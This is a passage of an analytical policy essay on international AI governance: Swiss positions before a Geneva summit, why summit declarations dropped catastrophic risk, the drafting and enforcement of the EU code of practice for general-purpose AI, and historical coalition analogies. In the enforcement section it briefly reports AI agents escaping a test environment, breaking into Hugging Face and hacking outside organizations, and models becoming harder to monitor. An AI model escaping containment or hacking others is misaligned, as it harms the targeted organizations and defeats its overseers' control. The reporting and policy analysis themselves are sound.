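A run of AI incidents began in July 2026, and calls to slow development followed in the autumn. Switzerland's position changed little at first. On July 6, at a UN dialogue in Geneva, the minister responsible for the summit, Albert Rösti, named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions as the threats to recognize, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Two days later he called for international regulation that is as lean as possible, according to *Schweiz setzt auf minimale internationale KI-Regulierung* (2026). The August priorities came after the first incidents. BAKOM's page doesn't mention the incidents, but it says the framework should stay open enough to accommodate new developments.

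In September, 22 heads of state and government called for stricter international oversight of the most capable systems, according to Reich (2026) in *Staatschefs fordern eine strenge Kontrolle von KI*. In early October, Schurter (2026) reported in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* that Swiss members of parliament from every parliamentary group wanted global AI risks at the center of the Geneva summit.

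The Swiss government opposes a motion by the Social Democrat Linda de Ventura and 14 others, who want Switzerland to use the summit to start work on a binding treaty to control severe risks from highly capable AI. Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reports that the government partly shares their concern. The government recommends that parliament accept a separate motion. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member who backs that motion, says it has support from all the parliamentary groups. His *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* (2026) says the motion calls for ambition at the summit and the money to match.

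Andrey wants an international basis for handling extreme risks, like those for nuclear energy and major banks, and independent laboratories to test models. He writes that the government hesitated at first and has since become bolder. But he is a campaigner who would like this to be true, and the government can support an ambitious summit without agreeing with him about its aims. When he wrote on November 25, the government had not announced any change to the theme or the two priorities.

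## Whether wider participation caused the summits' change of subject

Between Bletchley and New Delhi, the number of countries endorsing the summit declaration rose from 28 to 90, and catastrophic risk dropped out of the text. The newcomers may have cared about other things and pushed the subject out, but there are at least three rival explanations. The hosts had industrial reasons to change the subject. Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025 changed the American position. That same month, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model nearly as good as the best American ones, which made governments more anxious about competition.

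The dates help distinguish these explanations, because wider participation could have caused the change of subject only if it came first. The G7 is also a useful comparison, because it discussed AI throughout the period without admitting new members.

### The order of events

The change was sharpest in Paris, and most of the relevant dates are known.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 21–22, 2024 | Seoul summit; leaders look forward to an "AI Action Summit" in France |
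| June 2024 | Working groups start on the five themes for Paris |
| July 19, 2024 | Anne Bouverot, the French envoy, explains why "safety" left the title |
| November 5, 2024 | Trump wins the US election |
| November 26, 2024 | EU governments receive a French note on the summit's likely results |
| January 14, 2025 | The European Commission shows EU governments a draft statement |
| January 20, 2025 | Trump takes office; DeepSeek releases R1 |
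| January 30, 2025 | Date of the leaked draft, which has the final safety paragraph |
| February 10–11, 2025 | Paris summit |

The summits' subject changed before participation widened. Seoul had nearly the same signatories as Bletchley, yet it broadened the agenda, and France's new title for the next summit was already in use by the time Seoul ended. The governments that first joined in Paris had no say in either decision. The broader agenda may even have caused some of the wider participation, since a summit on jobs, culture and investment gives more countries a reason to come.

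Bouverot gave her reasons in the July interview with the Washington AI Network. She said "safety" tends to focus on risks and so keeps people from "being on the front foot". She also asked what a summit about frontier models would mean to citizens around the world, and said she would rather talk about detecting cancer. Testing would remain on the program, but she wanted no more voluntary commitments. In the same interview, she said nobody knew who would win the American election.

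The Council of the European Union's November note, *AI Action Summit* (2024), came three weeks after that election but describes work under way "since June". France proposed three main results: a platform to help all countries build AI capacity, more sustainable AI, and clearer global governance. The note's list of risks includes misinformation, discrimination and the digital divide. The list's closest reference to weapons is "malicious use", and it does not include loss of control.

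The dates are not quite conclusive, because a host can anticipate what others will want. France might have picked themes to attract the countries it hoped to invite, in which case their interests influenced the agenda before they arrived. Even if France guessed that Trump would win, it is unlikely to have chosen the themes to please him, because they included sustainability, inclusion and a larger role for the UN, all of which his government reportedly objected to.

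### The host's own reasons

France changed its mind about regulating powerful models before it had a summit to plan. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, reports that France proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, but about 18 months later, in late 2023, joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules. In between, OpenAI released ChatGPT and Mistral raised €105 million. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former digital minister, warned that the cost of complying with the Act "could kill Mistral".

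On May 21, 2024, the day the Seoul summit opened, President Macron received AI researchers and entrepreneurs at the Élysée. He told them that AI was a strategic priority and set aside almost €2.5 billion for it, according to the French Ministry of Culture. The following February, Bouverot told a parliamentary committee that the Paris summit had a clear economic objective, which was to put France and Europe on the world map of AI (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 31*, 2025). One member pointed out that the word "efficient" had appeared in a session title soon after Trump created a department of government efficiency. Bouverot replied that the organizers had chosen the titles well over two weeks earlier, and not for political reasons.

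The program and the banners at the venue are further evidence of the host's influence, because newcomers can object to a clause in a declaration but don't usually control either. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet write in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* that the program left out any follow-up on the companies' safety frameworks, and that banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction".

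French policy was not uniformly hostile to safety, however. Neuillé (2025) notes in *From Safety To Action* that France issued a joint declaration with China on safety and existential risk in May 2024, and announced its own counterpart to the AI safety institutes a week before the Paris summit. The government-appointed commission that dismissed much of the talk of catastrophe also wanted a World AI Organization to evaluate and oversee AI systems, according to its summary on the French government's website. France seems to have been willing to work on risk elsewhere while using the summit for other purposes.

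### What lower-income countries wanted

Bouverot said that wherever she went in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia, people told her they wanted to take part in AI and needed computing power, data and practical training to do it. In their statement on AI from the summit in Kananaskis, Canada, the G7 leaders likewise report hearing developing countries' worries about "disruption and exclusion" from the technology (G7, 2025).

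Both accounts are second-hand and come from governments that were promoting projects to meet these needs. They are still believable, because countries with little computing power have an obvious reason to ask for more. But countries can ask for computing power without asking to drop safety, and neither Bouverot nor the G7 leaders report that anyone asked to drop it.

The signing record also counts against the common view that wider participation caused the change of subject. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed at Bletchley and again in Seoul, where the ministers' statement was more specific about severe risks. Signing a text is weaker evidence of support than asking for it, and a small delegation may sign what larger ones have agreed. Still, all three governments could have objected to the subject by not signing, and they did not do so at either summit.

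France also consulted the public. The organizers' announcement, *Consultations ahead of the AI Summit*, reports that more than 10,000 citizens and 200 experts expressed "a strong demand for robust governance" of AI. The experts came from five continents and included academics and trade unionists, according to The Future Society's *Citizens and Experts Unite*. This counts against the view that a wider public wanted less attention to risk, but it doesn't show that people wanted more attention to catastrophe. Robust governance could mean strict privacy rules, and the participants were individuals who did not speak for governments.

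Some complaints from poorer countries fit neither side of the argument. At the French parliamentary hearing, Julien Nocetti, a foreign ministry adviser speaking for himself, described low-paid workers in the Global South who label the data from which dominant companies profit. A summit focused on opportunity could ignore that complaint as easily as one focused on safety.

### The G7 without new members

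On October 30, 2023, two days before the British safety summit at Bletchley, the G7 leaders said they looked forward to the summit and recognized "the need to manage risks" from advanced AI. In the same text, the *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), they also welcomed a voluntary code for developers, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. The first of the code's 11 actions is to test for risks before and after release. Under it, developers should consider whether a system could make it easier to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, find and exploit software flaws, copy itself, or train other models. They should also consider chain reactions that could affect an entire city.

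In the Kananaskis statement of June 2025, the leaders promised to speed up the use of AI in government and small businesses, meet its energy needs and extend access to developing countries. The word "risks" occurs once, in the sentence about disruption and exclusion. As Kraus points out, "safety" does not occur. The leaders kept the Hiroshima code but now presented it, under the heading "Unlock AI opportunity through trust-building", as a way for small firms to reassure their customers.

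So a group can drop the language on catastrophic risk from its statements without adding members. This shows that the AI summits' change of subject did not require new members, though they may still have contributed to it.

The G7 comparison has some weaknesses. A code for developers naturally contains more about weapons than a statement on prosperity, and the leaders' short 2023 statement is a fairer match for the 2025 one. The 2023 statement mentions risks only in general terms, so by that measure attention to risks fell less. The governments were also not the same, because five of the seven countries had changed leaders between the two statements. The Kananaskis summit was four months after Paris, so the G7 may have been following a trend that the AI summits had already set.

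Kraus describes a G7 statement on AI from Charlevoix in 2018, when, as in 2025, Canada was the host and Trump was president. That statement also focused on AI's benefits, but the leaders still promised to encourage companies to address security, safety and potential misuse. An optimistic theme and Trump's presence therefore don't necessarily keep the word "safety" out of a G7 statement. By 2025, though, many Republicans had come to see "AI safety" as a cover for left-wing social policy, which Kraus thinks made the administration suspicious of the whole subject.

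### Risk returns at Evian

When France hosted the G7 in Evian in June 2026, the leaders again treated frontier AI as a source of risk. In their *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), they cite the "rapid advancement" of frontier models. They ask finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the opportunities and potential risks, including those to the financial sector, and the group's cybersecurity experts to share more information. The passage is one paragraph in a statement about the world economy, and it doesn't mention biological weapons or loss of control.

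Recent events probably explain the paragraph. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reports that security experts feared Mythos, an Anthropic model built to find flaws in software, could strengthen attacks as well as defenses. The week before the summit, Trump had told Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its advanced models. Bitter's *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded by shutting two of them down worldwide. The leaders then discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let other countries use the models again, so at least part of their interest was in access.

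The Evian statement does not fit easily with a simple version of any of the explanations. France, which had given catastrophic risk a marginal place at the Paris summit, was again the host, under the same president. The American president was also the same as at Kananaskis. Egypt, Kenya and South Korea supported the statement too, so more governments backed its paragraph on frontier AI than had backed the Kananaskis text. The difference was that a model's abilities now worried banks and security agencies.

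### How much each explanation can carry

The host's aims explain most of the change in Paris, and wider participation explains little of it. France had these aims before the Seoul summit, stated them openly and controlled the program. Wider participation may explain more of what came later, because a declaration for 90 governments is harder to strengthen than one for 28, and a host that wants many signatures has a reason not to try. But if the newcomers had been the only obstacle, the founders could have issued a stronger text of their own, as ten countries and the EU had done in Seoul.

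The American change of government came too late to explain the Paris themes, but it is a better explanation of Kananaskis. Kraus quotes Ben Buchanan, an AI adviser in the Biden White House, as saying that the Hiroshima code was "built heavily upon" promises that companies had made to that administration. If so, the strongest G7 text depended on American support and could lose force when that support ended. Other leaders who wanted calmer relations with Trump during disputes over tariffs and Ukraine also had good reason to avoid the subject. The effect on New Delhi is less certain. Trump was in office for the whole year between the Paris and New Delhi summits, and the New Delhi text suited his government, but it also suited India.

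DeepSeek probably had the smallest effect on the agenda. In Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025), the Stanford scholar Rob Reich counts it among three causes of the shift, along with French ambition and the open-source movement. It may well have affected the mood in the hall, where Macron said that Europe had to "resynchronize with the rest of the world" (DFRLab, *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety*, 2025). Bouverot told the parliamentary committee that DeepSeek showed how open source could give new companies a cheaper and more agile way to compete. But according to Pouget, Macron had been promoting openness in AI since at least 2018, so R1 gave France a new example to support an argument it was already making. Broader competition mattered much more, and in France's case it is hard to separate from the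 host's industrial aims.

The drafts that EU governments saw on January 14 and 21, 2025, could help test some of these explanations. If the January 14 draft had a stronger passage on catastrophic risk, somebody weakened it in the 16 days when Trump took office and DeepSeek released R1, and both explanations would deserve more weight. If the safety paragraph was already in its final form, neither event can explain it. For New Delhi, the useful documents would be India's first draft and other governments' comments on it. If several new members asked to delete a passage on weapons or loss of control, that would be the best evidence yet for the common view that wider participation changed the subject. If the first draft had no such passage, that would suggest the change came from India as host.

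## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

In July 2025, five months after the Paris summit, the European Commission published a code of practice for AI companies. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to check whether their most advanced models could help someone build a biological weapon or could escape human control. Catastrophic risk stayed in the text even though about 1,000 people took part in the drafting. Some critics think the code emphasizes it too much, at the expense of other harms.

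### What the AI Act requires

The code adds detail to part of the EU's AI Act, which came into force on August 1, 2024. Article 53 sets duties for every company that provides a general-purpose model, such as the models behind ChatGPT. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", and Article 56 provides for a code on how to meet both sets of duties. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that the Act is a product-safety law, which relies heavily on technical standards for its operating rules. The code may serve in place of those standards until they exist.

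Much of the later dispute is about the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), which the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) reprints. It has three parts:

- The risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
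- It can spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model.

Companies must obey the AI Act, but they can choose whether to sign the code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in some other way.

This gave the drafters an advantage that no summit host had, because the duties in Article 55 would still have applied if the code had failed. Lawmakers had already put the subject on the agenda, and none of the 1,000 participants could veto a clause. Companies did have some leverage, because a voluntary code is of little use if no large developer signs it.

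### Thirteen drafters

The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) invited model providers, companies that build on their models, other industry bodies, civil society, copyright holders, academics and independent experts to take part. The AI Office, part of the Commission, divided the work among four groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three dealt only with systemic risk: how to assess it, how to reduce it by technical means, and how companies should govern it. Systemic risk had its own meetings and drafters, so participants who cared most about copyright did not take time from it.

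The AI Office also chose 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, who controlled the drafting. According to their *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the office selected them for expertise and independence, including a lack of financial interests, and considered gender and geographic diversity. Yoshua Bengio, who also led the International AI Safety Report, chaired the group on technical measures.

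The drafters had received 427 submissions from a first consultation when they published the first draft on November 14, 2024. A survey on that draft brought 354 more, and the second draft followed on December 19. The third came out in March 2025. According to the European Commission's *Third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, it had 18 commitments, 16 of which were about safety and security and applied only to models with systemic risk. The final text was due on May 2 and appeared on July 10.

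### The list of risks, draft by draft

DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* lists six systemic risks from the November draft. The table traces these six and two others through to the final text.

| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse | Listed | Compulsory | Compulsory |
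| Loss of control | Listed | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Cyber offence | Listed | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Harmful manipulation | Listed | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Automated AI research | Listed | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Large-scale discrimination | Listed | Compulsory if illegal | Conditional |
| Privacy | Not among the six | For consideration | Conditional |
| Environmental harm | Not among the six | For consideration | Conditional |

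The main change came in the third draft, when the drafters moved discrimination to an optional list that also included privacy. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), adds that environmental risks were removed altogether. The final text brought some of this back in a list of examples that companies "will draw upon" when they look for systemic risks. The list includes discrimination, privacy, the environment, child sexual abuse material and concentration of power.

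The difference between compulsory and conditional matters a lot if, for example, a company is about to release a model that is unusually good at biology and that employers will also use to rank job applicants.

The company must always investigate the risk of biological weapons. It must write scenarios, run tests at least as good as the best available and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. It must also define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. Outside evaluators must test the model too, unless it is no riskier than an older model already judged safe or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. If the company finds the risk unacceptable, it may not proceed until it has made the risk acceptable.

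The company must consider discrimination, such as bias against applicants, when it first lists possible risks. It then asks whether the risk meets the Act's definition. If it concludes that older, weaker models discriminate just as much, it can decide that the risk isn't specific to the most advanced capabilities and end the analysis. If it decides that the risk is specific to those capabilities, it must do nearly the same analysis as for weapons, though it may use another test of acceptability where measurable levels don't suit the risk.

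### What the companies gained

Catastrophic risk stayed on the list, but some of the duties attached to it became looser. The second draft required companies to define levels of risk "on a fixed and comparable scale" where possible, so that outsiders could compare companies. The corresponding measure in the final text has no such requirement. As at Seoul, each company sets its own risk thresholds, although it must now justify them to a regulator. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also dropped the second draft's numerical indicators, such as the percentage of risks for which a company had defined an unacceptable level.

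The provisions on publishing safety documents also became weaker. CDT notes that the second draft encouraged companies to publish these documents with sensitive parts removed, while the third required publication only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The final text keeps that condition. However, CDT welcomed the third draft's stronger requirement for outside assessment before release.

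The drafters rarely identify who asked for a change. In the second draft, for instance, they removed a requirement that the report a company sends to the AI Office match the one it uses internally. They explained that "some respondents" had found the requirement onerous and feared that it would lead company lawyers to restrict research on risks. Those respondents were probably companies, since only companies write such reports, but the objection isn't foolish.

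### The complaints about access

Providers had meetings that other participants did not. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) announced a meeting between providers and the chairs on October 23, 2024, on the grounds that providers are the code's main addressees under Article 56. In the second draft's account of the process, the drafters mention workshops for providers and meetings with national governments and the European Parliament, but no workshop or meeting for civil society alone.

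On April 30, 2025, two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, published an investigation based on interviews and lobbying papers. They found that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting and had weakened the rules, Euronews (2025) reported. The US government had also sent the Commission a letter opposing the code. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in one of the lobbying papers, which other participants could not answer because it was confidential. Some companies argued publicly. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, posted its comments on the first draft as *EU AI Act* (2024).

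Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports that the two groups then complained to the European Ombudswoman about conflicts of interest in the preparation of the code and said the Commission had failed to respond to their concerns. On June 30, with the text nearly finished, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access.

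The European Commission had said the AI Office's role was to guarantee that everyone in the process had access to the information and could "contribute meaningfully". This did not address the complaint, which was about time with the drafters. In a statement that opens *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the final text, the chairs responsible for the safety chapter wrote that they had used feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts. They acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" but did not say which ones they had made for whom.

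It makes sense to ask the companies that must carry out a test whether it is workable, but there is less reason to give them a separate hearing on how strict it should be. The workshops apparently covered the code's content in general. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the Act, thought the providers had won "important concessions", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, but he also said that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights.

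### Did catastrophic risk displace other harms?

CDT's complaint resembles the one that unions made about Bletchley. On this view, the law was meant to protect people's rights, but a group of experts made the code about weapons and machines escaping human control. CDT doesn't use the word "capture", but the charge would fit because a small group controlled the drafting, at least one of its chairs was well known for warning about extreme risks, and the code no longer made it compulsory to consider discrimination.

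The drafters gave two reasons for the change, one of them legal. In CDT's account, they read Article 3(65) to mean that a systemic risk must result from the capabilities that set the most advanced models apart. A chatbot from 2022 could already produce biased rankings of job applicants, but help with a biological weapon is a danger mainly from models with more knowledge than their predecessors.

CDT answers that the definition mentions fundamental rights, and that Recital 110, an explanatory passage in the Act, lists harmful bias and discrimination as examples. It argues that systemic risk grows with a model's reach as well as its abilities, since one popular model can spread the same bias to thousands of products. It also cites research in which larger language models processed African-American English better but showed more bias against its speakers. If that pattern holds generally, some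 discrimination does come from advanced capabilities.

The word "specific" in the Act's definition supports the drafters' reading, because a risk that weak and strong models pose equally is hard to call specific to the strong ones, however many people it reaches. Their reading also leaves a purpose for the mention of fundamental rights, since harmful manipulation stayed on the compulsory list and the code defines it partly as a danger to democratic processes and fundamental rights. But the Act did not force the change. The same definition was in force in December 2024, when the drafters listed specificity among their criteria and still put large-scale illegal discrimination on the compulsory list. They had warned that nothing in that draft was settled, so they may have thought harder about the law by March. They may also have been under pressure. Comments from companies asking for discrimination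 to come off the list would be good evidence of pressure, but the published excerpts from Meta's paper are about the burden of the draft as a whole.

The drafters' second reason was that other laws, including the rest of the AI Act, the EU's data protection law and the Digital Services Act, deal better with risks to rights. CDT replied that these laws have gaps. For example, the Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and many model providers run neither.

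Events since then have helped both sides. The Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large search engine, so the Digital Services Act now covers risks to rights from the best-known product of this kind. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), the researcher Lena-Maria Böswald calls that law the main framework for such risks, though she notes that it does not govern how companies build or train models. But the EU has postponed key rules for high-risk AI systems, which were among the protections the drafters had cited. Certain users of those systems will not have to assess the effects on fundamental rights until December 2, 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*), 16 months after the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on systemic risk.

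This looks more like a debatable reading of the law than capture. The drafters published the change and their reasons with a round of comments still to come, and the final text moved some way toward the critics' position. However, the change reduced the priority of discrimination more than it raised that of catastrophic risk, since weapons and loss of control had been on the list from the beginning.

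### Who signed

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Mistral signed too, despite its co-founder's earlier warning about the Act. Elon Musk's xAI apparently found the safety chapter, which covers catastrophic risk, easier to accept than the others. It signed only that chapter and must show in other ways that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright.

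Meta refused to sign the code, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice*, a working-group participant's page. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the Commission's list of signatories either, though their absence doesn't prove they refused. All three must still obey the AI Act if they offer covered models in the EU.

The safety chapter probably applies to fewer companies than the number of signatures suggests. Its drafters assumed that only five to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, so most of the smaller signatories probably have none. The drafters also warned that the chapter could come to cover too many models. Under the Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and hundreds of models may soon pass that threshold. Unless the Commission adjusts the threshold, a small staff could spend much of its time on models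 that are far from the frontier.

### Enforcement in late 2026

The Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On August 24 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been "very cooperative" until then.

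The chairs had recommended 100 people for the AI Office's safety unit, but it had 36 in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*) and about 40 in the autumn.

The first serious test came in July, before the powers took effect, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Yicai, 2026). By October the Commission was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, Euronews, 2026).

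It is unclear whether the Act covers these cases, because it generally exempts testing before a model's release. The code, which both companies signed, is broader. Its signatories recognize that they should also assess risks during development, and they commit to isolating models so that a model cannot copy itself out. But the code is a way of showing compliance with the Act, so breaking a commitment about testing may not be enough for a fine if the Act doesn't apply.

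The rules of procedure are also unfinished. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that under a draft from October, each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period in which the Commission can impose a fine, up to a limit of ten years.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. That month several nonprofits, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to go beyond asking questions by conducting evaluations and, if necessary, imposing fines and removing models from the market. They pointed out that the most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare about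 themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

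## Three coalitions with richer or more powerful partners

Companies loosened some duties in the EU's code, but they couldn't change its subject because the AI Act had already set it. Most coalitions have no law that sets their agenda. When a stronger partner joins, the other members can rely only on their own agreements and the option of leaving. Three American cases show what has happened in that situation: the campaign to freeze nuclear weapons in the early 1980s, the Partnership on AI, and a deal between OpenAI and a children's advocacy group over a California ballot measure.

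Only the first coalition addresses a catastrophic risk, nuclear war. The other two address AI's harms in general, so they can show how a stronger partner gets its way but not how catastrophic risk drops off an agenda. The same questions apply to all three: what the founders wanted, what the stronger partner brought, who wrote the text, what changed, and what the weaker partners did about it.

### The nuclear freeze

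In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defense researcher in Massachusetts, wrote a short statement called *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*. American peace groups had been campaigning separately against particular weapons, and she wanted to give them one demand, that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop the "testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons", along with the missiles and new aircraft meant to carry them. Earlier treaties had limited the number of some weapons but left both sides free to build better ones, which a freeze would also stop. The freeze applied equally to both countries, which made it harder to dismiss as surrender.

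The organizers planned to win over towns and churches before going to Congress. In November 1980 voters in western Massachusetts endorsed a nuclear freeze, including in many towns that Ronald Reagan carried the same day. In June 1982 as many as a million people demonstrated in New York, and that fall the freeze won in nine of the ten states that voted on it.

In *A Winter of Discontent* (1990), a book about the campaign's growth and decline, the social movement scholar David Meyer says the proposal attracted so many people partly because they could read different things into it. Pacifists saw a first step toward disarmament, while former officials saw a way to get arms talks moving again. Supporters could therefore avoid deciding what would come next, but politicians eventually decided it for them.

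Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, introduced a freeze resolution in March 1982, earlier than the organizers had planned. They brought press attention, staff and a route to a vote, which the campaign could not have got so quickly alone. They also controlled the text, and replaced Forsberg's call for the two countries to adopt a freeze with a call for them to "decide when and how to achieve" one. This made the freeze a goal that negotiators could pursue for years while both countries kept building weapons.

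The House of Representatives rejected a similar resolution in August 1982, by 204 votes to 202. After Democrats gained seats in November, the House passed a new resolution on May 4, 1983, by 278 to 149. Members had amended it during weeks of debate. Under one amendment, a freeze would lapse if the two countries didn't agree on reductions within a set time. Even without the amendments, the resolution would not have stopped any weapon, because Congress could keep paying for new ones until a treaty existed.

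Soon afterward, on May 24, the same House voted 239 to 186 to release money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads and the kind of weapon Forsberg wanted to stop. Since 278 of the House's 435 members had voted for the freeze, at least 82 must have voted for both the freeze and the missile. Some of them belonged to a group of Democrats, including Les Aspin and Al Gore, that supported the MX in return for Reagan's promise to be more flexible in arms talks. The freeze resolution had committed its supporters to so little that they could vote for it and still make that trade. In October the Senate voted 58 to 40 to set the freeze aside.

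Issues such as jobs or clean water never displaced nuclear war as the campaign's subject, but the campaign lost the commitment. AI campaigners could lose theirs in the same way if, for example, a legislature endorsed a ban on superintelligence as an objective for future talks and then voted to subsidize the companies trying to build it.

The local groups resisted this. By the end of 1983 the campaign was asking Congress to stop funding tests and new deployments for as long as the Soviet Union also refrained from them, a demand that legislators couldn't satisfy with a statement. It also set up a committee to support sympathetic candidates. Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate for president, endorsed the freeze in 1984 and lost 49 states. Interest faded, and in 1987 the campaign merged with SANE, an older peace group.

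### Whether the freeze failed

Meyer returned to the decline in *Institutionalizing Dissent* (1993), arguing that the American political system is open enough to take in a movement's moderate supporters without granting its demands. Reagan's government resumed arms talks and softened its language, and members of Congress offered a vote, so people who had mainly feared war had less reason to march. Those who still wanted a freeze had fewer allies.

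In *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003), the historian Lawrence Wittner counts the same concessions as results. Reagan had come to office hostile to arms control. In April 1982, at the height of the campaign, he said that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and in June his negotiators began talks on long-range weapons. Wittner credits the wider antinuclear movement, in Europe and America, with helping to bring about the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. Jeffrey Knopf's *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) makes the narrower claim that the freeze campaign helped push Reagan into the talks.

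Knopf's claim is easier to support, because the talks began within months of the campaign's largest protests and the White House was openly worried about the campaign. The 1987 treaty came years later and has other plausible causes. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, accepted terms that his predecessors had refused, and Reagan himself disliked nuclear weapons more than many of his advisers did. The MX missile is more modest evidence of the campaign's influence. Reagan wanted 100 of the missiles, and Congress eventually stopped at 50. The freeze movement was one of several reasons, along with cost and the lack of a convincing place to put them.

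The two sides mostly agree about what happened. Campaigners who wanted to stop the production of new weapons got almost nothing, but those who wanted to make nuclear war less likely may have gained a lot. Forsberg's statement included both aims, since she called the freeze a step toward reducing the risk of war.

Calling this agenda capture would be a stretch. Kennedy and Hatfield used their control of the drafting to replace a demand with a weaker one, but they did so in public, they shared the campaign's concern about nuclear war, and the campaign lobbied for their resolution. If the organizers made a mistake, it was treating the vote in May as the test of support instead of the vote on the missile three weeks later.

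### The Partnership on AI

Large technology companies, including Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft, formed the Partnership on AI in September 2016. They said they wanted to develop good practice and give people a place to discuss AI's effects. Here the stronger partners were the founders, and their critics joined later. VentureBeat (2020) reported that by October 2020 the group had more than 100 member organizations, over half of them nonprofit, civic or human-rights groups. The companies brought money and access to the people who build AI, while the other members brought expertise and their membership made the group look less like an industry body.

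One of them, the digital-rights organization Access Now, wrote when it joined in 2019 that ethical principles "can only be a first step" and that governments had to back them with binding safeguards. It left about a year later, giving two quite different reasons in its resignation letter.

The first is about influence. Access Now found "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" in the Partnership and saw no sign that membership had changed the companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil-society groups regularly. The second is about aims. Access Now wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that allows mass surveillance, and had concluded that the Partnership's publications could never match that position.

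The second reason, disagreement among members, would have been enough by itself. The Partnership's members included Amazon and Microsoft, which were among the best-known sellers of facial recognition, and the American Civil Liberties Union, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had led or supported campaigns to ban it. No position could have satisfied all five. The Partnership published an educational guide to the technology and took no view on whether anyone should use it. That outcome suits companies that sell facial recognition, because they can keep selling it in the meantime.

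Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, told VentureBeat in response that changing industry practice takes a long time, that the group's programs had been running for only two years, and that it was "already starting to see evidence" of results. She cited a competition to detect deepfakes, in which Facebook and Microsoft took part, and work on fairness and transparency that she thought had influenced how some companies dealt with those problems internally, though she declined to name the companies. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership decided case by case where it could have the most effect and wasn't always in the best position to take a stance.

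Lyons was probably right that a year is a short time in which to judge the Partnership. It had also opposed using algorithms to predict which defendants are too risky to release before trial, so it could take a definite position on a harmful use of AI. But her best evidence was confidential, so outsiders can't weigh it. The group's papers were also hard to assess because its staff wrote them and it rarely disclosed which members had contributed. A reader couldn't tell whether a cautious sentence came from a civil-rights lawyer or a company that sells cameras to the police.

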